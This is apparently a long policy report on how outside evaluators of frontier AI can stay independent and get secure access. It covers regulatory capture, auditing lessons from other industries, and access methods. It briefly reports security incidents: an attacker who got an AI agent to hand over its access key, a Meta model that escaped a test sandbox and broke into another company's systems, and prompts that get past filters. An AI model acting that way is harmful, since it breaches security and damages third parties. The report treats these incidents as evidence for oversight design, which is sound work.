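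Evaluators can withhold some examples of a fault they report and use them to test the repair. Suppose a tester finds 40 prompts that get past a filter and gives the company 20 of them. After the repair, none of the disclosed prompts work. If 15 of the 20 withheld prompts still do, the company has patched the examples rather than the weakness. If only one does, the repair was probably good. This method takes more work, and withholding examples may be irresponsible if attackers are already using them.

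### Staff who change sides

When an official joins an AI company, the company gains someone who knows what worries the regulator, which arguments have failed to persuade it and whom to call. Two experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have covered Mistral. Another expert recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, had gone to work for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

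Developers can also gain influence through people who go to work in government. Companies have helped fund technical advisers there, including congressional staff. The former staffer quoted above said such expertise sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This could be because the advisers weaken good rules or because they explain why some proposals wouldn't work.

The experts disagreed about how much this matters. Two didn't consider the revolving door a major issue in AI at the time. Others expected it to grow once governments had rules to enforce, and one compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts lacked industry ties. Job moves are public, but most of the conversations that follow aren't, so a suspicious sequence of events like Microsoft's two seats doesn't prove influence.

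### Has anyone shown capture in AI?

Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the industry's actions moved a policy away from the public interest before calling it capture. Most studies of capture in AI look at how companies try to influence policy, which is only part of that evidence.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities, research organisations and civil society, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed the experts a list of possible channels and asked which currently mattered most.

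| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promoting voluntary standards; warning that regulation would help China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners |
| Influence on academia | 10 | Research funding, computing power, advisory posts |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details; publicising favourable examples |
| Status | 7 | Officials' respect for technical expertise and famous executives |
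| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles, jointly hosted events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money for sympathetic candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | Large numbers of comments on one framework |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing down standards bodies |

These are counts of interviews in which experts considered a channel important, so they don't measure how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody from the major developers. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, as in Stigler's theory. At the time, there were hardly any rules on general-purpose AI to capture.

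The November 2026 study by Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite less evidence than most other groups in comments to federal agencies. But businesses also comment through trade associations, which cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did in comments of the same length. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies write informally and leave the legal case to their associations.

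Tran and colleagues also checked how often organisations cite their own work, which would be one way to control the evidence officials see. About half of businesses' comments did so, but this share didn't differ reliably from other groups'. Thirty-eight organisations, ten of them businesses, made 55% of all such citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed at the time, compared with 38.5% for universities. They couldn't test whether any of this changed a rule, because many of the proposals had not led to one.

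Birhane, Angius and colleagues go much further in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), where they report 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms and want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. The researchers searched news articles about large international AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The most common patterns involved shaping the public debate, and breaking or stretching existing laws on matters such as copyright and privacy.

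This is good evidence that companies use many of the methods that other industries have used, but it doesn't measure how many policies were captured. A company can break copyright law without influencing a regulator, and a company that calls a law "red tape" may fail to persuade policymakers. News coverage of big events also tends to feature the largest companies, so the articles may exaggerate their share of the influence.

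### The drafting of the EU Code

Almost a thousand people and organisations took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice in 2024 and 2025, and independent experts led the working groups. The Commission also invited the companies that make general-purpose models to separate workshops with those experts. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies privileged access and left civil society with far less opportunity to influence the text.

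There was a reasonable case for the workshops, since the companies would have to follow the Code and knew which tests were practical, but there was also good reason to worry. An expert from a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the earliest stage of drafting a law may matter most, because it sets the framing, and that powerful companies tend to be more involved then. The expert also said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior Commission members held in 2023 were with industry.

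The final text includes independent testing and a promise not to retaliate against evaluators, and Meta refused to sign it, so it is hard to argue that the companies simply got what they wanted. But the Code lets them choose their evaluators and decide, at least at first, whether an exception applies. The evidence establishes unequal access, but to show that the workshops led to capture, someone would have to compare what the companies asked for in them with the changes between drafts, and then explain why the earlier wording would have been better for the public.

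### Can safety arguments lead to capture?

Some critics think concern about AI safety itself helps the companies. Yew and Judge argue that companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support their own safety commitments but call the science of evaluation too young for strict laws, and that these positions don't fit together well. When California was considering SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, Anthropic wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Research that improves the tests then makes the voluntary commitments look more respectable, while binding law can wait until the science is ready.

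In its comments on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google wanted priority for technologies that protect privacy and said this would make it difficult to give the authorities direct access to datasets. A measure that really protects people's data can therefore also keep an overseer from seeing it.

Unlike Yew and Judge, who worry that talk of safety will prevent binding rules, Dickinson worries that it will lead to them. He expects new AI-specific laws to help the largest companies, because they are the best organised and regulators depend on them for expertise. He would rather leave AI mostly to general laws on harm, fraud and contracts, which the courts can adapt case by case.

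Both arguments have weaknesses. The science is immature, as Paskov and colleagues show at length, though this may also be a convenient excuse. They conclude that standards need a permanent body to keep them up to date, which is a better answer than waiting. Yew and Judge claim only that people should also ask what else safety measures do for the companies, not that the measures are ineffective. Anthropic's position has also changed. In November 2026 Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which is hard to explain as an attempt to keep everything voluntary.

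Dickinson's supporters could reply that this is the kind of rule a rich company can afford, but the barrier would be low compared with the cost of building a frontier model. One economist told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulation keeping out competitors "just simply doesn't apply" when a single training run costs billions. SB 53's main duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the law gives the largest developers little protection from small ones. General laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, which is too late for the accidents that worry people most.

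When a company benefits from an argument, overseers have reason to check it carefully, but the benefit doesn't show whether the argument is true. Developers benefit from claims that their models are powerful and dangerous, which make the models sound impressive, and from claims that their models are safe, which help sell them. An overseer who rejected every claim that benefits developers would have to reject both.

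## What happened in other fields when firms had a hold over their checkers?

Studies of AI policy show how companies might influence the people who check them, but not how much this changes what those people report. In a few older fields, researchers have measured the effect by getting a second opinion from someone outside the company's influence, or by watching the same checkers work under different terms.

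### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor every year. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times for about a day each, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

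The court had added safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

These rules didn't make the audits reliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but three visits to a typical textile plant, with laboratory tests, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them largely as a formality.

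The trial covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers put about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, assigning each of these plants an auditor at random and paying the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. If an auditor invents readings at ten plants and the back-checks are independent, there is an 89% chance that the colleges will check at least one of those plants.

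In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. An auditor with ten plants would earn 175,000 rupees less by dropping from the top group to the bottom.

To find out how honest the usual system was, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% were actually in that range. Auditors presumably favored readings just under the limit because very low ones were more likely to attract attention. They also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, perhaps because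 inventing a reading just under the limit cost less than documenting a very low one. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system reduced these false passes by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. Auditors still reported that 39% of the plants were just below the particle limit, while the colleges found that 14% were.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the researchers assigned and paid them than when the plants did. Because this compares the same firms, the improvement can't have come from the new system attracting more honest ones.

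The plants also polluted less under the new system. When the researchers measured pollution at the plants about six months after the last audits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that Duflo helped to found, gives this as a 28% reduction. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

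The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

The estimated reduction in pollution depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had long records of violations. Even so, the trial's evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than its evidence on how much pollution fell.

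### Which part of the new system worked?

The trial can't be used to separate the effects of each part of the package, because every plant in the new system got all of it. With only 473 plants, testing each part separately would not have produced useful estimates.

They also expected the parts to depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have brought in business even with the colleges' back-checks. Random assignment without a fixed fee might have left auditors with too little money to take the measurements. The trial's results therefore aren't evidence that a scheme with only central payment will work.

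The study offers some clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. When bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, auditors under the new system reported about 0.26 standard deviations more pollution, with no similar jump at the other plants. The researchers didn't assign the bonuses at random, so something else might have changed at the same time. They also found tentative evidence that auditors at plants outside the new system became more accurate after a surprise back-check.

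Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they stress that both figures depend on strong assumptions. They also warn that the results could weaken over time if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors, which a two-year trial might not reveal.

Gujarat adopted the main ideas in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can choose who checks a plant. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms* adds that the scheme included fixed fees and rechecks by experts.

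India's national government followed with audit rules in August 2025. According to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, these also use random selection and bar auditors from projects on which they or their firms have consulted. But Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. Researchers closely managed the system tested in the trial for two years, and a national bureaucracy may not run one as well.

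### Who pays for bond ratings?

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P) both used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*). During those four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

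In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's bond ratings with Moody's. S&P's ratings were lower while investors paid it. After it started charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality.

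The date of S&P's switch wasn't random, and the comparison doesn't show which agency was right before it. S&P might have been too harsh. But if it had simply become less harsh in general, its ratings should have risen for other bonds too.

Later research, which Duflo and colleagues describe briefly, points the same way. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared the judgements of two teams within a single agency on complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored the ratings afterwards was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

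Charging the people who use a rating doesn't guarantee independence either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so they too may welcome a generous rating. A business that needs a certificate before using an AI model could likewise prefer a lenient evaluator, even though it didn't build the model.

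### Examiners inside banks

Government examiners work on the premises of the largest American banks for long periods, an arrangement that Dario Amodei compared with embedded AI evaluators. These examiners have legal authority to see internal documents and question staff.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks, hesitated to contradict their own bosses and sought consensus until their findings were much weaker. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim relied on interviews conducted after the crisis, when people may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were. But the criticism came from inside the New York Fed, which had no obvious reason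 to invite it.

The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations before the Fed dismissed her after seven months. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published parts of the recordings in 2014. In one, officials discuss a deal that a senior supervisor considered legal but shady. After a meeting with Goldman about it, one official suggests telling the bank that the Fed's questions weren't necessarily criticism, because the officials didn't want to discourage it from disclosing such deals in future.

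Fed staff worried about staying on good terms with Goldman, even though the Fed could demand information from it. METR and Redwood had much the same worry about OpenAI when they wrote up the Hugging Face attack, and they had no power to make OpenAI let them in. A legal right of access may weaken the incentive to stay on good terms without removing it, since a company can still choose to answer questions slowly and literally rather than promptly and helpfully.

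Segarra claimed that the Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The Fed denied this and said it had fired her over her performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding who was right about Goldman. The recordings cover one team at one bank, and Segarra chose what to record, so they can't show how common such caution was.

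Much broader evidence exists on what happens when different supervisors take turns. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used a legal rule that makes federal and state supervisors alternate at the same bank. The supervisors apply the same rating system, and neither side chooses when its turn comes. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered examinations between 1996 and 2010 of state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets, which supervisors visit every 12 or 18 months.

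The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who also raised ratings more often. Banks also reported more bad loans under federal supervisors. Loan quality wouldn't fall every time federal supervisors took over, so the difference probably came from how strictly supervisors made banks account for their loans. The banks that state supervisors treated more leniently were more likely to get into severe trouble later.

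In 2013, Agarwal and colleagues attributed the gap to how much supervisors cared about the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption, in which they included the revolving door, as the reason. A year earlier, they had written that capture could explain some of the differences between states. A state official who spares a struggling bank because it lends to local farmers may be making a mistake, even if the bank did nothing to influence the decision.

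These banks were much smaller than Goldman Sachs, and their supervisors came and went, so the study doesn't measure how working permanently inside a bank affects an examiner. Its main lesson for AI is that if only one evaluator ever works inside a developer, nobody can tell whether it is strict or lenient. Having two evaluators take turns at the same company would at least show whether one is stricter than the other.

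### Boeing's own certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its work, because it doesn't have enough engineers to check every component of an aircraft. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually at Boeing, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed them, although they acted on the FAA's behalf.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. The plane had new software called MCAS that could automatically push its nose down based on readings from one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered the software and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

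In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, 39% reported having perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a US House committee investigation published in 2020. These employees had technical knowledge and full access to the company, but they also had a Boeing manager who could affect their careers.

The FAA also lacked information. During development, Boeing expanded MCAS to operate at lower speeds, but the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed didn't know this when it made its decision. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. A jury later acquitted the only one to face trial.

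Besides delegation, a bad design and Boeing's hurry to compete with Airbus contributed to the 737 MAX crashes. Aviation had also become very safe over decades in which the FAA delegated a great deal of its work. But full access clearly didn't help enough when Boeing employed the people who had it. In 2020 Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf at large manufacturers.

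AI developers do much of their own safety testing without such delegation, and their staff don't formally act for a regulator. A closer comparison would be a future law that let a developer's own safety team certify its models. Embedded evaluators who keep an outside employer are better placed than Boeing's certifiers, provided the employer doesn't depend on the developer for income.

### The revolving door in nursing homes

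People who worry about evaluators having friends and former colleagues at AI companies often want to restrict job moves between evaluators and those companies. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992) tested some of the assumptions behind such rules in a study of Australian nursing-home inspectors, *In and Out of the Revolving Door*.

A study of nursing home inspectors found three separate attitudes that people tend to lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes had in meeting standards, and not being tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Past jobs didn't predict the other two attitudes, but hoping for a future job in the industry did.

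None of this did much to explain how strictly inspectors enforced the rules. An inspector who sympathises with a home's manager may still write down that the fire door was locked. Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture depends more on the situation than on a person's history, and they consider it a flawed policy to restrict hiring inspectors from the industry or inspectors' moves into it.

More worryingly, they also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency than softer ones. Suppose half of an agency's inspectors are tough, and it always hires equal numbers of each kind. If 20% of the tough ones leave every year but only 10% of the soft ones, tough inspectors will eventually make up only a third of the staff. The agency will have become more lenient even if no inspector changed their mind. A ban on industry jobs would help only if those jobs were the reason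 the tough inspectors left.

Nursing homes are numerous and fairly simple to inspect, and inspectors have rules specifying what to look for. Personal sympathies might matter more when an AI evaluator has to decide whether an ambiguous result is alarming. James Kwak's account of cultural capture in finance suggests they would, but the nursing-home study can't test this.

### Research on Meta's terms

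In 2020, Meta let a group of outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US election. The terms were generous compared with those AI evaluators usually get. The academics took no pay from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the content of their papers. Meta's staff handled the raw data, largely to protect users' privacy.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison served as an observer of the project. When the first papers appeared in 2023, he wrote in the journal *Science* that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission", shouldn't be a model for the future. Meta had decided that the project would happen, and the academics depended on its staff to tell them what data existed and what was feasible. They were free to draw their own conclusions, but they could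 have missed questions without knowing it.

A later dispute shows how this can affect a result. One experiment compared Facebook users who had the normal feed, which an algorithm arranges, with users who saw posts in chronological order. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm during the experiment, around the time of the election, and that these reduced the amount of unreliable news people saw. The normal feed in the study may therefore have been better than the one people usually got. This could have affected the result without anyone altering the data or pressuring the researchers. An AI company could similarly give evaluators full access to a model during a month when its monitoring was unusually strict.

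### Hiring audits that few employers posted

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, one of the first laws to require audits of algorithms. Employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for bias by sex and race, and must post a summary of the results.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these summaries. They found 18 audits, fewer than one for every 20 employers, and 13 of the notices the law requires employers to give job applicants.

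The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer that uses no such tool, one that uses a tool but believes a manager makes the real decision, and one that ignores the law all look the same from outside. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because they couldn't tell from the missing audits which employers had complied.

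The law also allows a more troubling kind of selection, because an employer that doesn't like its audit results might decide, perhaps on a lawyer's advice, that the law never covered its tool. The published results would then be better than those of the typical tool. The EU's Code of Practice has a milder version of this problem in its exception for models similar to earlier ones. But there are far fewer frontier developers than employers in New York, so a regulator could ask each developer to explain a missing evaluation.

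### What carries over to AI?

The same checkers report differently when the firm they check no longer chooses or pays them, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's audit firms did so within a year, and S&P's ratings changed in a very different industry. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over, because many of Gujarat's auditors sold reports without taking the measurements, whereas AI evaluators have repeatedly published results that must have been unwelcome to developers. Paying evaluators centrally would also change little for METR, which depends on developers for access rather than fees. None of these studies tested what happens when someone other than the firm controls access.

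Random assignment would be harder in AI. Gujarat had several dozen audit firms, but perhaps only two or three groups in the world can properly test a model for a particular danger. Assigning them at random would stop a developer from picking its favourite, but each group could expect to be assigned to the same developer again soon. AI evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments would save effort but also give evaluators more time to grow close to the company's staff.

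Back-checks depend most on having a settled standard. The concentration of particles in a chimney has a unit and a legal limit, and two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar results. If one AI evaluator finds that a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time and another finds 20%, the second may have written better prompts. If evaluators earned a bonus for matching the back-checker, the team that found the danger could then lose it. A second team could still rerun the first team's tests on the same saved version of the model and compare the logs. This would catch invented or selectively reported results, but not a danger that neither team had looked for.

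Strict bans on changing jobs are probably harder to justify in AI than in nursing homes, because they would exclude a large share of the people who understand the systems. The bank recordings and the Boeing case suggest paying more attention to who can end an evaluator's career, and to whether the evaluator's own bosses support an unpopular finding.

Honest reports also have little effect unless somebody acts on them. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were mainly those the regulator was likely to punish. The rest polluted about as much as before, even though their auditors had become more truthful. Outside the EU, there is seldom a regulator that can impose comparable penalties in response to an AI evaluator's report.

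## How can outsiders get deep access without leaking secrets?

Developers often cite security when they limit what outsiders can see. A frontier model is very expensive to train, but its weights are a set of files. Anyone who copies them has the model, and the developer can't take the copy back.

### What could go wrong

RUSI consulted 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, for its report on secure access, with support from Google. The report sorts the threats into seven categories. An attacker might steal the model, or learn enough about the training methods to build a similar one. Someone with permission to alter the model might plant a backdoor. Attackers might learn how to get past the safeguards. The other three are familiar from ordinary office security: someone exposes files by accident, a criminal steals an evaluator's password, or an account stays open after the work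 ends.

In February 2023, Meta sent copies of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Even modest access can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that output probabilities can expose details of a model's architecture. A language model computes a few thousand internal numbers, then uses a fixed formula to turn them into a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. If a model has 4,000 internal numbers, its lists of scores can vary in only 4,000 independent ways. An evaluator who collected 5,000 full lists could work out how many internal numbers the model has, which a competitor would like to know.

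Evaluators can also leak what they remember. One who has seen a training method fail at one company may steer a rival away from it without meaning to. Guarding against leaks also takes up the time of security staff, who may be scarce.

This argument is serious, but there is little evidence that evaluators in particular leak secrets. RUSI acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical and that its examples don't necessarily come from outside evaluations. One example is a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accuse of stealing AI secrets. Developers already trust large numbers of employees with sensitive material, so a few vetted evaluators working on the same computers shouldn't add much risk. Evaluators who store secrets on their own systems are a bigger worry.

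### METR's security record

In February 2026, METR described how it protects companies' information. It has six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR checks the backgrounds of new staff and trains them with mock questioning. It also warns them not to confirm that METR lacks access to something, because people could work out by elimination what it does have access to.

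The first of METR's two security incidents happened the following month. According to METR (2026), a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app switched off the login check. An attacker found the server and got one of the agents to hand over its access key by asking for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests also use very large amounts of credits, and because a developer had provided the credits for free, so there was no bill.

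In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally put a database query tool online with a bug that could expose unpublished data. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but some outputs from restricted models had been included by mistake. METR took the tool down during the attack and put it back online a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually reported the bug.

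METR's internal barriers limited the damage in March because the researcher had no access to sensitive material. In May those barriers had already failed. The attackers tried the tool in passing, and METR was lucky that they apparently didn't find the bug. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. Smaller evaluators probably can't afford as much protection.

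An outsider's test environment can also be dangerous. According to a Meta statement quoted by Willison (2026), a mistake by Meta's outside tester, Irregular, let a Meta model reach the internet during a test, and the model then broke into another company's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents of their own.

### Structured access

With structured access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and evaluators send requests through an API that returns only the results. Besides text, the API could return the activations from a chosen layer, or fine-tune a copy of the model on the evaluator's examples and let the evaluator query that copy.

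This would have prevented a leak like LLaMA's, but the answers can still reveal a lot. A full list of a layer's activations has as many entries as the layer is wide, so one request reveals the width, which would otherwise take thousands of lists of scores to work out. The developer could return less. For example, an evaluator checking whether a model guesses its users' politics could upload a classifier and get back only its accuracy. But evaluators often need to explore the activations before they know what to look for.

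The main drawback is that the developer has to build and maintain an interface that most customers don't need. So far developers have used this method mostly for fine-tuning and output probabilities.

### Working on the company's machines

Developers can also let evaluators work with confidential information inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way for outsiders to publish conclusions based on material the company keeps private, such as details of training and computing power. METR's team at Anthropic works on company hardware, which makes it easier to prevent copying and to end access when the work is done.

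Evaluators working inside a company can answer questions that they couldn't answer through an API. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

This approach takes up staff time on both sides, and it can't stop evaluators from remembering what they saw.

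### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave could let an evaluator test a model when the developer won't share its weights and the evaluator won't share its test questions for fear they will end up in training data. The enclave is a part of a computer's hardware designed so that even the computer's owner can't read its memory.

The two sides first agree on a program that loads the model, gives it the questions and returns a score. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed statement identifying exactly what it loaded. Each side checks the statement and, if it matches the agreed program, sends a key to unlock its own encrypted data. The program runs inside the enclave, and only the score comes out.

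Both sides have to inspect the program carefully, because it could be written to leak the weights in its answer. Limiting the size of the answer helps. If the weights take up a terabyte and each test can return only 10 kilobytes, copying them all would take 100 million tests.

Enclaves shift some of the trust to the hardware maker. An attacker may also learn secrets indirectly, for example by measuring how long calculations take. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. They think such privacy tools must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. No published outside evaluation of a frontier model appears to have used an enclave.

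### Cryptographic proofs

A developer can also prove certain facts about a model without sharing its weights. The developer first publishes a hash of the weights, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. It then runs the model on the evaluator's questions and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the evaluator confirm that the answers came from the weights with that hash. The evaluator learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal.

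Similar methods could apply to training data. A developer might prove that a dataset contains none of 1,000 listed papers on dangerous viruses. But a check for exact copies would miss paraphrases, and the developer would also have to prove that it trained the model on that dataset and nothing else.

Producing these proofs takes far more computing power than running the model, so they are probably impractical for a full evaluation of a frontier model today. They are also only as useful as the claim being proved, so even a valid proof that a model failed a badly designed test would be weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

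### Answers without the conversations

The best evidence of how people use a model is in their private conversations. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups study such conversations without reading any of them: METR, a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, and an Oxford laboratory that studies how people process information. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

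The groups used Anthropic Insights, a tool the company had built for its own research under the name Clio. A researcher writes a set of questions, such as what task the user is working on. Claude reads each conversation in the sample and answers the questions. The tool counts the multiple-choice answers, clusters similar open-ended ones, and drops any cluster with too few people or conversations. The researcher gets descriptions and totals.

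Each group had a sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary chats, while METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) states that all the samples came from personal accounts, so the studies don't cover Anthropic's business customers.

Users' privacy seems to have been well protected. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London the results and two weeks to identify users, and they couldn't identify any. They linked one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

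Accuracy is a harder problem, because nobody can check the answers against the conversations. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Stanford team prepared its questions. For each question, the team compared a Claude model's answers with its own on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the team reworded the questions until all the answers matched. Even on ten new conversations, a perfect score would be consistent with a true accuracy as low as about 74%, and this score is weaker evidence because the team had used the same ten conversations to improve the wording.

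WildChat users also behave differently from Claude users. Anthropic found that some questions worked on WildChat but produced misleading categories on its own data, so it removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions.

Anthropic warns that the tool tends to exaggerate problems. If a question asks for a flaw in every conversation, Claude will find one, and it may label a correct answer "overconfidence" because the answer has no caveats. The company therefore strongly advises against using the clusters to measure how common harms are. The advice is statistically sound, but a safety evaluator would want that measurement. Multiple-choice questions with a "no problem" option should work better.

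The Stanford study also shows why it helps to have the researchers' own account. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of the conversations they could assess involved consequential or high-stakes work. Anthropic summarized this as "over half of Claude conversations", but 34% of conversations contained no task to assess. If the 56% excludes those, as it seems to, the share of all conversations is only about 37%.

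Anthropic's contracts let it review the work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and information that could help people break its rules. It removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mostly because they described how users bypassed its safeguards. It gave the researchers its reasons, and published the data it gave them so others can check their analysis.

But Anthropic chose groups it already knew, drew the samples and ran the tool. It also found the pilot slow and expensive. The partnerships began in February, and by August only Stanford had finished its paper.

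| Method | What outsiders get | What stays hidden | Main drawback | Use on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Outputs and selected internals | Weights | The developer must build the interface, and answers can reveal the architecture | Limited, mostly fine-tuning and output probabilities |
| Company machines | Records, systems and staff | Whatever the company excludes | Staff time; people remember secrets | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
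| Secure enclave | An agreed result | Weights and test questions | Hard to run at scale | Apparently none published |
| Cryptographic proof | Confirmation of one precise claim | Weights or data | Enormous computing cost | Apparently none published |
| Aggregates only | Totals and descriptions | Individual conversations | Errors are hard to detect | Anthropic's pilot |

### Who controls the tool?

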